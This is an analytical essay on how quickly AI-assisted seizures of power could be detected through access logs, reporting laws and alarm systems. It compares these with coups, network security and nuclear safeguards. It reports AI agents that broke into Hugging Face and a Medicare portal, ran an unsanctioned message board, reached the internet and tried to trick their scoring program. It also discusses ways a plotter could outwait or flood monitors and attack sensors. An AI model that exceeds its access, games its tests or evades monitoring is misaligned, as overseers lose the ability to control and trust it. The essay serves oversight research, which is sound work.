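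Secret loyalties give reviewers more opportunity to detect a power grab. In such a plot, an executive would have a company's internal AI systems train their successors to serve the executive secretly, and each generation would pass the loyalty on until an army bought a system that had it. Forethought wrote in 2025 that doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult with the technology of the time, because the training took so much technical work. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over AI research and fewer people watch the process.

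The executive has to wait for at least one generation of models and for an army to test and adopt the result, which would probably take a year or more. A log that covers training runs could give reviewers that time to notice the plan. But researchers also train models with hidden goals for good reasons, such as learning to detect such goals, so reviewers could misjudge the training run. If they do, they may never see another suspicious entry, because the executive can give the order at any time once the army has deployed the machines.

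Hacking also requires an army with many autonomous machines, but the attacker doesn't need any influence over how they are built. The attacker would have to find flaws in many systems and exploit them simultaneously, disabling some machines and taking control of others. Forethought thinks this is more plausible if one AI project has designed most of the systems, because they may then share the same flaws. Luttwak similarly attributes Chun's success to South Korea having merged three security organisations into one, at American urging, which left no rival force to restrain him.

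The evidence from 2026 bears most directly on this route. In the spring, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. Finding flaws may therefore already take less time than when human experts had to do all the work. But no army appears to have replaced its soldiers with autonomous machines on anything like the scale Forethought has in mind, so the target doesn't yet exist.

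Anthropic also gave Mythos to a group of large technology companies and a bank so that they could repair their systems before other developers caught up. These repairs make an attack harder, but a plotter who has already found enough flaws may hurry to use them before they are fixed. The plotter's search for flaws might then appear in a log only days before the attack, among many similar entries from people looking for flaws to fix.

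Of Forethought's military routes, only a secret build-up of force works if the state's army has adopted no AI. A company or an official would design new weapons and produce them in automated factories, without human workers who might report what they were making. Building an army now takes many people a long time and is nearly impossible to hide, but Forethought expects AI to change this. In its scenario, a company openly builds factories and general-purpose robots for commercial reasons. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make small armed drones.

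An outsider could see nearly all of that preparation, but none of it would be illegal until the order to convert the factories. The last step would take longer than in the other military routes because it includes production. If the chief executive had designed the drones in advance on a logged model, a relevant entry might appear in the log months before the conversion. Otherwise, the first entry might not appear until the conversion began, which could still leave days or weeks to respond. All of this is speculative, since nobody has tried to convert a large automated factory in secret.

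In the remaining route, which has no sudden beginning, a head of state uses AI to win elections, watch opponents and find weak points in the constitution, and removes the checks on the office one at a time. Powell and Thyne's data can't show how long this takes, because they deliberately exclude leaders who seize extra powers for themselves and removed 52 such events from the earlier lists. In Forethought's scenario, the leader first puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency and gains exclusive access to it. The leader's party then wins landslide victories, and the government prosecutes selected opponents. The leader secretly orders a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and uses it as an excuse for emergency powers, then finally dissolves the legislature.

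This route would probably take years, because courts and elections follow their own schedules even if AI can write a legal brief in a minute. In that time an access log could collect thousands of entries, most of them for legitimate government and party work. The final decree might take a day to issue and enforce, but the action window may already have closed by then, for example if the leader has replaced the electoral commission's staff with obedient AI systems. The speed of the last step is therefore a poor measure of how much time anyone had to respond.

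### How much could AI speed up preparation?

Forethought's argument that someone could seize power very quickly starts with the number of AI workers. Forethought assumes that AI systems will need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work. A leading company could then run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. A plotter who could divert 1% of them would have 50 to 500 million, more than the workforce of most countries, and the diversion might not stand out in a record of total computing use.

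These workers would also think faster than people. Forethought suggests that in one day an AI system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking. It concludes that a single project's AI systems could contribute more thinking to military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

This doesn't mean that the whole of the preparation would go 30 or 365 times as fast. Suppose that preparation used to take a time *T*, that a share *p* of it consisted of thinking, and that AI does the thinking *s* times faster while everything else goes at its old pace. If the steps have to follow one another, the new total is

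*T* × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to an imaginary plan that would take people 24 months to prepare.

| Share of the time spent on thinking | If AI thinks 30 times faster | If AI thinks 365 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.4 months | 12.0 months |
| 90% | 3.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 99% | 1.0 month | 0.3 months |

If half the time is spent on physical work or waiting for other people, even an enormous gain in thinking speed only halves the total. If nearly all of it is spent thinking, two years can shrink to about nine days. Finding software flaws is close to the bottom row, which is why hacking has the shortest preparation time of the five routes. Building weapons is closer to the top row.

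Forethought would object that AI will speed up physical work as well, but somebody would first have to build the robots, the factories that make them and the power supply for both. That might take years even if it went faster than any industrial expansion in history. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run now and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. Cheaper robots would let a plotter do more jobs at the same time, but in Forethought's scenario the company raises trillions of dollars before it builds its industrial base.

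Armies adopt new equipment slowly too, and three of the military routes in the table can't begin until they have done so. Competition between states could speed up adoption, as Forethought argues, particularly if one state feared an imminent war. But a faster arms race would mostly make a coup possible sooner, and might not change the time between the plotter's first suspicious act and the last one.

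A plotter who relies on a temporary lead in AI has less time. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects those months to matter more as progress accelerates. If rivals or government agencies will have similar systems in six months, a plan that takes two years would be little use. The lead might last much longer if a government put all development into one project. A cautious plotter with less time to prepare might give up rather than hurry.

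Mistakes are another reason for delay. If a plan has 100 steps and an AI system completes each one correctly 99% of the time, it completes the whole plan without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 90%. This calculation understates the chance of success in ordinary work, where a system can notice an error and try again. It is more relevant to steps that would expose the plot if they went wrong, such as breaking into a military network. A plotter can rehearse parts of a coup in simulation but can attempt the real one only once, so they would probably want to spend time testing even if the AI worked very quickly.

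### Christiano's warning

Christiano's view is more alarming. He leads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control, and until 2026 was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In lectures in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. He expects AI to start automating AI research, and thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. In April 2025, Forethought noted broad disagreement about when AI would surpass human experts, but reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought this would plausibly happen within five or ten years.

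Christiano is talking about AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people could no longer stop. A president or an executive who uses AI to take power is a different case, though it would use many of the same abilities. Christiano's evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks the attack followed almost the same steps as a takeover attempt would, but the agents had no ambition to take over completely and did not treat people as obstacles. The attack is good evidence that AI agents can carry out a long intrusion without instructions, but much weaker evidence about governments and armies, which don't depend only on computers.

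He also concedes that no quantitative model or set of comparable events supports any particular probability. His subjective estimate is that the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. His three-year forecast is about when a takeover might happen, not how long it would take, so it would be equally accurate whether an attempt that began in 2028 lasted an afternoon or a year.

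Part of Christiano's argument suggests that a human plotter would have to go more slowly. He says current training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers punish the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. An executive who told such a model to instil a secret loyalty in its successor couldn't be sure it had done so, even if it reported success. Forethought acknowledges the related danger that AI systems used in a coup might later seize power for themselves. A plotter who understood these risks would want to check the work, which takes time and may require help from people who could reveal the plot, though a reckless plotter might skip the checks.

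Christiano expects AI systems to have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and the design of new weapons. How much AI could shorten a seizure of power depends largely on which of these the plotter needs. If hacking and persuasion are enough, nearly all of the preparation is thinking, and the whole attempt might take a few weeks, far less than the months the Portuguese officers spent finding allies. If the plotter also needs machines that can hold a capital city, building and deploying them would still take years in 2026.

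## How quickly has unauthorised AI activity come to light?

A plotter who needs only hacking and persuasion might finish within a few weeks. In 2026, OpenAI took nine days in one case and up to 54 days in another to recognise that its AI agents had broken into someone else's systems. The agents were looking for answers to tasks that OpenAI had set. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have planned either break-in, and nothing suggests that a senior insider hid either one. In both cases, OpenAI had records of the activity before anyone there understood them.

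### Three sets of break-ins

The table treats an incident as recognised once the developer knew that its own AI was responsible. Dates for the Medicare portal are in Australian time.

| Incident | First break-in | Developer recognised it | Victim learned of it | Public learned of it | Break-in to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Noticed it itself, around 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's part |
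| OpenAI agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent on the 10th | 24 September | 97 days |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |

Anthropic's case has the least precise dates. In July, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Claude models broke into the three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's case may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents.

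### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On Thursday 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had detected an intrusion by autonomous AI agents earlier that week. Hugging Face did not know whose model the agents ran on. Its alarm system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, had flagged the attack. The company then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

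Hugging Face took about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend, to shut the agents out, if the last recorded action marks the moment it did so. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's internal systems to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. A later timeline by Hugging Face, reposted in part by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, but puts the agents inside the company's systems for only about two and a half days. They may have spent the first two days preparing elsewhere, which would reconcile the two accounts. Hugging Face recovered the actions in its timeline from logs on a code sandbox, and according to OpenAI's report, the agents took over a program on another company's computers on 9 July.

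OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems. Five and a half hours later, its staff stopped the tests that were causing the activity, still unaware of any connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

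In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had noticed the attack, stopped it and told the public. Without that announcement, OpenAI might have taken longer to see that the stolen credentials were part of a larger attack.

### OpenAI's earlier warnings

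Nine days is also a low estimate of the delay, because the agents had been misusing OpenAI's own systems since the spring and its staff had seen some of it.

The agents worked in isolated environments but shared a server that supplied them with software packages. On 12 May one of them left a message on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Others replied and added their own requests, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access.

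On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to the same message board. They traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the server, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July, less than two days after the new server came online. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

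The delay before recognition therefore depends on which event starts the count.

| Starting point | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|
| 20 April: agents write their first known file to the server | 91 |
| 12 May: first message to other agents | 69 |
| 26 May: agents reach the internet through the server | 55 |
| 27 June: responders trace the activity and let it continue | 23 |
| 11 July: agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 9 |

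The 27 June alert is the most troubling for anyone who hopes an access log would expose a plot. The responders understood roughly what the agents were doing and could have stopped the test, but they saw no need to, so the activity did not yet count as detected. They had an innocent explanation because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack. The agents entered Hugging Face two weeks later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

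Outside investigators have not checked most of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is the only source for the dates from April to June. Those dates are easier to believe because they embarrass the company, but there may have been other warnings that it did not find or publish. Outsiders stationed inside the company might have had a better chance of finding them.

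The investigators found that the agents tried to tamper with logs. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes attempts to trick the program that scored the test, involving about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI also found such attempts, but none that changed the logs its monitors read. The records seem to have stayed accurate, so better record-keeping would not have helped anyone recognise the activity much sooner.

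### Eight weeks in OpenAI's files

The statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, gives researchers aggregated data. An OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than a public model was researching medical spending when it broke into the portal and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to Australia's parliament, puts the breach between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Other accounts give 18 June, which was still the date in California and in universal time.

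Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in until OpenAI began searching old records of its agents' work after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, but the company waited at least another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people even with partial information.

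OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an email address for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time.

OpenAI took up to 54 of the 97 days between break-in and publication to recognise what had happened, then held back the warning for at least 29 days. The government took another 14 days to read, check and pass it on. The delay after recognition alone lasted more than six weeks, and a plotter who needed a month would have finished before Services Australia opened the email.

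In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that Australia's government might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wants investigators to find out why government systems missed it. They may have missed it partly because the agent did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything, and the portal was an old system that held no sensitive data.

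The first public account was also incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' visits to three other government sites appeared normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

### Cases nobody has found yet

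These intervals cover only break-ins that someone eventually found. A break-in from last winter that a company still hasn't discovered has a longer delay than any in the table, but nobody can count it. The average delay across all incidents must therefore be longer than the average across the known ones, unless the undiscovered cases are very recent.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' work back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. If it finds a break-in from November 2025, the break-in will have gone unrecognised for nearly a year. OpenAI has so far informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Many of these incidents may be trivial, and OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else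 as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins at Australian government sites. That is reassuring about those sites if the reviewers knew what to search for.

Detection seems to have become faster since the summer. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and testing, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. Kwon credits this monitoring with letting the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The 48 hours may have begun with the hack or with its discovery, but either way two days is shorter than the 29 or more that OpenAI waited in the Medicare case.

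OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That would have been within about two days of the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. This is plausible, since the agents wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what the attack looked like, so catching the same attack is an easy test. The next attack may look different, and an alert still has to reach someone who takes it more seriously than the on-call staff did in June.

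### Would a human plotter be found sooner?

A senior insider would be better placed than these agents to deflect suspicion. The agents had no one to explain away their behaviour, yet the staff who investigated in June still accepted it as part of a test. An executive could label the search for flaws in military systems a hacking test from the start, choose who reviews it and tell worried staff that it is being dealt with.

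A power grab may also lack an outside victim like Hugging Face, whose security team noticed intruders in its systems and had every reason to act. Someone who trains a secret loyalty into a model does all the early work inside the company, on systems they are allowed to use, so there is no intrusion for an outside organisation to detect.

The agents were also careless about secrecy, leaving readable messages for one another on a shared server. A person can keep their motive out of the files. But if they delegate the work to AI agents, the agents' written reasoning might reveal the plan, though only if someone monitors it. Before July, OpenAI had focused such monitoring more on internal coding than on research and testing.

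A plotter's agents could attack the monitoring too. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 credentials, including some for the sensors of the company's own security tool. This happened more than two and a half hours after the tool had raised the alarm and almost three hours before responders began stopping the tests. There is no sign that the agents used the credentials to stop the sensors from detecting them, but someone who wanted to hide a coup would have good reason to do so.

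A human plot would be easier to find in some ways than the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had to search billions of agent runs to find. Far fewer people have privileged access to a frontier model, so checking whether their use fits their duties would be a much smaller job. Plotters may also need help from colleagues, any of whom could talk, whereas the agents needed no human accomplices. A planned seizure of power also has opponents with a strong motive to look for it, but nobody had a comparable interest in watching an old statistics portal.

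These advantages depend on who the plotter is. A junior employee who uses unguarded agents to attack outside systems would probably be found at least as quickly as OpenAI's agents were, now that companies are watching for this. A chief executive or head of state who prepares quietly within their official powers could stay hidden for much longer. The 2026 cases show how long honest reviewers can take to understand an odd record even when no one is misleading them, and they are unlikely to be faster when someone is.

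### Deadlines that start at discovery

California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report serious incidents to an authority. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives the deadlines for the first two. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour limit.

The last row is a hypothetical in which each rule covered the Medicare break-in and OpenAI recognised it on 12 August. It uses the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

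| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour limit, a suitable authority such as the police | New York State | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
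| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Annual reports from a new oversight office | No general duty to publish incident reports |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, for companies that signed it |
| Medicare report due | 27 August, 69 days after the break-in | 15 August, 57 days after | 17 August, 59 days after |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in. Any of the three deadlines would have brought the warning forward by two to four weeks, but none could have brought it forward to July, because OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in. If *D* is the time a developer takes to discover an incident and *L* is the legal limit for reporting it, the report arrives at most *D* + *L* after the event. Even if legislators set *L* to zero, the Medicare report would still have taken up to 54 days. A deadline would have changed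 nothing in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can even discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that spends $500,000 a day searching its old records takes on a new reporting duty with every incident it finds, which it could avoid by not searching. New York's wording may also allow some delay after discovery, because a company that is still gathering facts could argue that it has not yet determined anything. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its delay over Medicare.

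SB 53 also covers only "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at a statistics portal that hurt nobody would probably not qualify. The early stages of a coup might not qualify either, when an executive is using a model that does exactly what it is told. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI has said it would welcome.

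If someone at the top of a company led the plot, that same person might decide whether the company has discovered anything. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public, so an employee who suspects a plot could report it there. It also helps that the office belongs to a state government, which a plotter in the federal government would not control.

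### Regular reports on internal use

The summaries required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act are due every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, even if no one has discovered an incident. Both laws also require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Companies must follow the plans they write, but neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans.

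The EU code asks signatories to describe a model's past and expected uses, including any use in developing other models, and to protect against insider threats. It is less clear whether the EU's underlying AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

Quarterly reports are slow compared with a coup. If something happens on a random day, the next report is due about 45 days later on average and 90 days later at worst, plus the time it takes to write. A developer can start using a model internally and announce it between two reports. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* therefore recommends a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

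It also recommends telling regulators, in confidence, how many people hold each level of access and how many security violations the company has recorded. A sudden rise in the number of people with unrestricted access might prompt a useful question. But a company can report only what it has understood by the time it writes the report. If OpenAI had compiled a summary on 30 June, it would have left out the Medicare break-in eleven days earlier, because nobody at the company had noticed it yet.

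## How fast must detection be to leave time for a response?

OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a plotter had needed a month to seize power, nine days would have left about three weeks to respond. If the plotter had needed only a week, the discovery would have come two days too late. Defenders can stop a seizure only if

publication + noticing + confirmation + response < action window.

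If reviewers overlook the plotter's first log entry and pick out one from a week later, the lost week counts as noticing time.

### An eleven-day plot

Suppose a log publishes each entry after one day. Reviewers need nine days to find the entry that matters and two more to confirm that the use was illegitimate. The company then takes a day to cut off the user and alert the authorities, so the process takes 13 days in total. The numbers are illustrative, but they follow the pattern of the certificate cases, in which noticing an entry took far longer than publishing it.

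| Change to the process | Total delay | Against a 31-day window | Against an 11-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 days | 18 days to spare | 2 days late |
| Publication within a minute | About 12 days | 19 days to spare | 1 day late |
| Noticing time halved | 8.5 days | 22.5 days to spare | 2.5 days to spare |

The publication delay is probably the easiest to shorten, because engineers can do it with better software. But here that saves at most a day, which isn't enough to stop the eleven-day plot. Halving the noticing time saves four and a half days, though the company might have to hire more reviewers or build better filters.

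The nine days could also be an average. Suppose reviewers read the log every 18 days and always spot the entry when they do. They would notice it between 0 and 18 days after the plotter starts, depending on the start date. The other three delays take up four of the eleven days, which leaves seven for noticing, so the reviewers would catch the plot in time 39% of the time (7/18). Reading the log every nine days would raise this to 78%. But a plotter who knew the schedule could start just after a review and succeed under either schedule. Reviewing the log on randomly chosen days would remove that advantage.

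Some power grabs would leave too little time for any process of this kind. A president might prepare a coup without using a logged model until the last morning, then use one to draft the orders six hours before the seizure becomes irreversible. Reviewers who took a day to notice the log entry would be too late, however fast the other steps were. An automatic alarm might go off within minutes, but people would still have to understand it and act. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours after an alert to stop the tests that had caused it. The same delay here would leave half an hour, and stopping a president who commands soldiers is much harder than stopping a test on your own computers.

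### Schwartau's formula

The security consultant Winn Schwartau set out the same condition for computer networks in *Time-based security explained* (1998). In an article for Times Higher Education, he recalls working it out with a colleague. He thought the computer industry relied too much on barriers such as firewalls, whose strength nobody could measure, even though people could measure how quickly they noticed an intruder and responded.

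Schwartau writes the condition as

*P* > *D* + *R*,

where *P* is the time for which a protection holds an attacker back, *D* is the time it takes to detect the attack, and *R* is the time it takes to react. A bank can estimate *P* for a vault from how long a cutting torch needs to get through the door. For a network he sets *P* to zero, because he doesn't trust any estimate of it. The network is then exposed for *D* + *R*.

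His example is a jewellery shop whose plate-glass window breaks at the first hammer blow. Sensors detect the break within a second. The alarm takes 20 seconds to call the police, who need 20 seconds to judge whether the call is genuine and another 20 to send a car. The car arrives one to four minutes later. Careful robbers therefore allow themselves two minutes, and the owner has to ask how much they can take in that time.

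In Schwartau's network example, software detects the attack in ten seconds, but the reaction takes nine minutes: two to notify someone, five for that person to reach a place where they can act, and two to fix the problem. Schwartau considers five minutes a generous estimate for his audiences, whose staff may be at lunch or on a plane. He also mentions cases in which notification alone took 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. the following Monday.

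A faster police response saves some of the shop's jewellery even if the robbers escape, because they have less time to take it. Speeding up the response to an access log brings less of this partial benefit, because a seizure of power is closer to all or nothing. In the eleven-day example, cutting the delay from 13 days to 12 does little good, because the response still comes too late.

Schwartau also leaves insiders out of his network example. Someone with privileged access to a model is already past the barriers and the sensors, so only the work they still have to do delays them. The government can sometimes add to that work. For example, if an army buys its AI systems from several unrelated suppliers, a hacker has to find several sets of flaws. That lengthens the action window without speeding up detection.

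He thinks that people have completely overlooked reaction, and his advice would suit an AI company. He says managers should agree in advance how to react to each kind of alarm, so that the person on duty can act first and call the managers and lawyers afterwards. He has seen companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no such policy.

A company could adopt a rule that certain alarms suspend a user's access before anyone has confirmed the misuse. In the original 13-day process, reviewers notice the entry on day ten. If suspension takes an hour, someone whose plot needs eleven days loses access to the model almost a day before finishing, and reviewers can spend two days confirming their suspicion while the plot is stalled. The rule fails if the plotter no longer needs the model, has a copy of the weights or can order staff to lift the suspension.

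### Ten false alarms a day

Acting before confirmation also means suspending many innocent people. Suppose privileged users run 1,000 sessions a day and an automatic alarm wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Reviewers then face about ten false alarms a day. If each real plot sets off one alarm, they have to work through about 3,650 false alarms for each real one if a plot occurs once a year, or about 36,500 if one occurs once a decade.

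A plot would probably involve more than one session. If it involved 50 in a year and the alarm flagged all of them, about one alarm in 74 would be real. That is much better than for a single session, but a reviewer would still be right to expect an innocent explanation for almost any alarm. OpenAI's on-call staff accepted an innocent explanation in June, two weeks before the break-in.

False alarms lengthen confirmation because people have to check them. If each alarm takes a reviewer half a day, five reviewers working every day can keep up with ten alarms a day. Four reviewers would fall behind by two a day. After 30 days they would have a backlog of 60, and a new alarm would wait 7.5 days before anyone opened it. That wait would lengthen the 8.5-day process in the table to 16 days, and the eleven-day plot would succeed. A plotter who knew this might set off false alarms on purpose.

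Reviewers can investigate fewer false alarms by waiting for a pattern. Suppose that 200 people run the 1,000 daily sessions, five each, and that reviewers investigate only users who set off at least three alarms in a week. If false alarms are independent, about one innocent user a week will reach that threshold, whereas reviewing each alarm separately would mean 70 investigations. In practice, false alarms would cluster around certain users, such as someone whose job is to test a model's hacking ability, who might set off three in one morning. Waiting also delays detection. A plotter who triggers one alarm every three days can work for six days before the third, and one who triggers them less often may never reach the threshold.

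The alternative is to act on each alarm at once. If that means suspending an account for an hour, ten suspensions a day may be tolerable, and the company can easily reverse them. Larger responses are harder to undo. If a company shut down a model that several ministries relied on, or if officers refused a president's lawful orders because of an alarm, the response could cause a crisis even though there was no plot. The more harm a response would do if the alarm were false, the more evidence it should require. But the quick, reversible responses work best against junior staff, and stopping a head of state may require a drastic one.

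The war in Iraq followed from governments' wrong conclusions about the country's weapons programmes. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, cites the war as a reason to take care before enforcing a treaty.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments do not divert uranium or plutonium into weapons. Its standard agreement calls for the "timely detection" of such diversion but doesn't define "timely". An advisory group of technical experts spent several years on the question and proposed figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

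The IAEA starts from the conversion time, the time a government would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the government has already built every workshop it needs, practised with substitute materials, and assembled and tested the rest of the bomb. The conversion time therefore covers only the work on the missing material, and excludes the time needed to transport it and put the finished bomb together.

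The conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. The timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, come from the 2001 edition. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes inspections are exactly as far apart as the goal allows, the diversion happens on a random day, and the next inspection always reveals it.

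| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Chance that inspectors find out before conversion is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 23–33% |
| The same materials in compounds or unused fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 23–70% |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 33–100% |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 25–100% |

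In the 2001 edition, the IAEA wrote that detection time should roughly match conversion time, unless it had already concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The goals for used fuel and low-enriched uranium match the upper end of the range of conversion times, but the goal for metal is a month, which is three to four times as long as the conversion takes.

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calls this gap puzzling. He checked the conversion time of 7–10 days against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Oak Ridge probably didn't produce enough uranium for it until after 14 July 1945, and the metal took about two days to reach Los Alamos. The last finished parts left for the Pacific on 26 July. He infers that Los Alamos made them in nine days or less with 1945 technology, so the conversion time looks realistic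 and the one-month goal too long.

Cochran thinks a stricter goal wouldn't solve the problem because ten days is also too short for a diplomatic response. The IAEA's staff have to report to its Board of Governors, which reports to the UN Security Council, and then other governments have to put pressure on the offender. In Iran's case, according to the Belfer Center, the board didn't declare that the country had broken its agreement until the end of 2005, more than three years after this had become obvious. Detecting a diversion within an hour would have saved very little of that time. Cochran concludes that countries without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold enough of these materials for a bomb.

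In *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, presented at the agency's 2014 symposium, Gilinsky and Sokolski urge the agency to admit which plants it can "safeguard" and which it can only "monitor". Safeguarding means detecting a diversion early enough for others to prevent a bomb, while monitoring means learning about it afterwards. They say the agency can only monitor plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. By these definitions, the 13-day process above safeguards against a 31-day plot but only monitors an 11-day one.

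The critics make a good case on the arithmetic, but they judge the goals by a worst case that few governments could match. A country that still had to build its workshops would need much longer than ten days. Frequent inspections are also expensive. Bragin, Carlson and colleagues at Australia's safeguards office report that in 1997 the IAEA spent two and a half times as much on interim inspections, including those needed to meet the timeliness goals, as on full checks of plants' stocks. They add that nobody intended the goals to be applied mechanically. Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency can't afford to meet the goals everywhere and that many of the plants concerned pose very little risk.

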